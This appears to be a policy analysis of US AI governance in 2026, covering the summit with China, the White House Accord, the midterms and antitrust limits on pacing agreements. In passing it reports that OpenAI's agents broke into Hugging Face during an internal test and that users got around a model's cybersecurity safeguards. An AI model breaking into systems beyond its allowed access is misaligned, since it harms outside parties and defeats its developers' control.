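| Measure | Danger it addresses | Who has to comply | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on early access | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that officials learn of too late | Nobody, since companies volunteer | Almost none |
| June withdrawal of two models | Users getting around cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic | Little, since research could continue |
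| November rule on remote access | Chinese labs using American chips abroad | Operators of data centres and their suppliers | Slows Chinese labs |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Automated research outrunning safety work | Every American frontier company | Slows American labs |

The three government measures limit who can get a model or a chip. A safety rule also has to deal with a model that goes wrong inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. No spying or smuggling was involved, so the three measures probably would not have prevented the break-in.

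A safety law would also give companies a standard to meet. The export control law that officials used against Anthropic may work in an emergency, but a developer can't tell from it how much testing is enough.

Measures aimed at China, such as a ban on renting chips to Chinese labs, are easier to pass because they avoid the usual objection that regulation lets China get ahead. Someone who wants a safety law therefore has a reason to attach chip controls to it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who did so in Biden's, asked Congress to tighten controls on the technologies China needs and to require independent audits of AI developers, according to The Week's summary of their New York Times article. Their package might attract votes from both parties, but Beijing would probably see the controls as further proof of containment, as it did Amodei's essay.

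### Whether public alarm helped the September summit

Pressure at home can help governments cooperate if it strengthens officials who already want a deal. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift its oil price controls by the end of 1980. All three promises were unpopular with powerful people at home.

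In each government, however, a minority already favoured the policy foreigners were demanding. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, acted reluctant in public while letting other countries push him into a stimulus he privately wanted. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder about oil imports. Putnam concludes that the foreign pressure would have failed without these minorities, and that they would probably have lost without it.

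Trump's White House had a similar minority in September 2026. Bessent, Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, often argued for more scrutiny of AI, and Bessent also led the AI talks with China. If he negotiated an agreement requiring American companies to report incidents, it would strengthen his side against Sacks. That would fit Putnam's theory, but it isn't evidence that Bessent planned it.

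The order of events suggests that the outcry over Amodei's essay did not start the talks with China. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to open a dialogue on AI. By the time the essay appeared, the two governments were already planning to discuss frontier safety risks in mid-September, according to NDTV. Bessent had also feared for the banks since at least May, before the Hugging Face break-in.

Public alarm may still have made AI more prominent at the summit. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the planned meeting, attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. But officials and voters were reacting to the same incidents, so both could have become more worried without either influencing the other.

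The content of the agreement supports the same conclusion. Between May and September, Bessent's focus moved from non-state actors to incident warnings. The July break-in explains that change better than an essay published in mid-September. An incident channel also requires very little of companies or voters in either country, so leaders could have agreed to it without much public pressure. A joint limit on training would be a much better test of whether voters can influence a president, because it would impose costs on businesses he listens to.

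### The White House Accord

Five days after the date set for the summit with Xi, Trump had lunch with the leaders of American AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text asks each company for four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
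2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. It has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards they would use. The White House has since begun to fill the gaps. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January.

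Domestic pressure probably contributed more to the Accord than to the summit. Trump started planning to summon AI executives only after the argument over Amodei's essay began, and the Accord was part of a wider effort to persuade a sceptical public to accept AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the signatories, needed little convincing to allow outside scrutiny, since both had promised on the day of the essay to host evaluators. The Accord mainly extended a weaker version of that promise to companies that had not made it, including Meta.

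Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that two people in the dispute understood the Accord differently. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" under Trump's leadership. The text fits both views, because it says that putting the steps into law may make sense later. If auditors find serious problems, Congress will have better evidence for a law. But a president who wants to avoid a law can point to the Accord and say that companies are already dealing with the problem. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" AI, which makes this use of the Accord more likely while he is in office.

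The Accord came too late to help at the September summit. It could in principle help later, because Chinese state television had asked Washington to show first that its rules worked on American companies. Audits with published results would partly show this. A private promise between Trump and six executives shows much less, because Chinese officials cannot check it. Beijing is also unlikely to find it reassuring that the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, the new body that co-ordinates the US government's dealings with AI companies.

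### What the midterms changed

A month before the November elections, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI executives were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Congress had been under growing pressure to regulate AI, but Garekar found that its leaders had no firm plans.

Democrats then won both chambers, but the new members do not take office until January 2027, so their votes cannot yet show whether Congress has changed its position. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, but this is weak evidence of a shift because she had already sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill. Better evidence would be a member who opposed binding rules in September and supports them now.

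The election has a clearer effect on who controls the agenda. Johnson, who cited China when he rejected a moratorium, can expect to lose the speakership to a Democrat, along with much of his power to block votes on bills. That could matter even if no returning member has changed position.

The election could make domestic regulation easier to pass, but it would do less for an agreement with China. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so Democrats could not approve one without many Republican votes. Trump can make smaller promises without the Senate, as he did with the incident channel, but a later president could drop them just as easily. A Congress that wants safety rules may also want tighter chip controls. The American win-set for a deal with Beijing, Putnam's term for the range of agreements that could win approval at home, might therefore stay about as small as before.

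### How Beijing might read American restraint

If the United States adopted strict rules at home, China might take them as a sign of good faith, partly because the United States would be giving up something valuable. Chinese officials would find a law that delays every frontier model by months harder to dismiss than an essay about slowing down, which a company head can publish without sacrificing anything.

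Domestic rules would also make American promises easier to believe. At Bonn, other governments worried more that Congress would stop Carter from keeping his word on energy than that he would cheat, so his team had to convince them he could deliver. An American president who promised Xi a cap on training would face the same doubt today, because no AI safety law gives him the power to enforce it. China has less of this problem because it already requires its companies to register and test their models.

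Moving first can also work. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the Bonn bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return, but he kept his promise because breaking it would have hurt him politically and diplomatically. This is only modest encouragement for a country dealing with a rival, since Germany and Japan were allies Carter needed for much else.

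Some Chinese commentators read American restraint as weakness. Qi quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, who thinks American companies want everyone to slow down because Chinese models are improving fast and staying ahead is getting harder. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge. Someone who believes this would advise Beijing to keep going, which is the response American opponents of a slowdown fear.

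The sceptics have some evidence. Musk publicly backed Amodei's call, but he also joined Zuckerberg and Huang in raising concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the three stalled it, according to Hindustan Times. Altman says he agrees with Amodei, but a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch is trying to weaken state regulation.

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face break-in, so Ma overstates the case when he says that no company will. It paused one kind of training, slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The pause was short, since Epoch AI was already scoring a model called GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

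How Beijing reads a new American law would depend largely on what else is in it. If outsiders could confirm that training had slowed, and Congress had not added new restrictions on China, the law would be hard to explain as containment. If the same bill tightened chip controls, a Chinese official could accept that America was being careful at home and still think it was trying to hold China back. A mistaken Chinese belief that America was weakening might also do less harm than Americans fear, because Chinese labs are short of advanced chips and greater confidence would not get them more.

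### Why American companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies might try to avoid the deadlock in Washington by agreeing among themselves on a slower pace, but the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Another law protects some joint research, but it covers only part of what a pacing agreement would involve.

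Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

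Critics on the left and right distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that pacing would create a cartel, and questions the independence of the evaluators who would police the pacing. One of them, METR, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is paying another, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

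These critics have a point, because a real safety agreement and a cartel could look much alike from outside. In both, competitors agree to release better products more slowly. The companies would save money on research while customers waited, and a court could not rely on their good intentions. An agreement on how to test models carries less risk than one on when to train them, because the companies would still compete to build the best model. The Accord already commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, and the competition authorities could issue guidance on which subjects to avoid.

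A law would avoid most of the problem, because companies would not have to agree on anything if Congress ordered every frontier company to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Amodei says regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also binds companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. But fear of China is one of the main reasons Congress has not passed such a law. Until it does, a cautious company can safely slow down only by itself, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. A company that does this risks losing ground to American competitors as well as Chinese ones.
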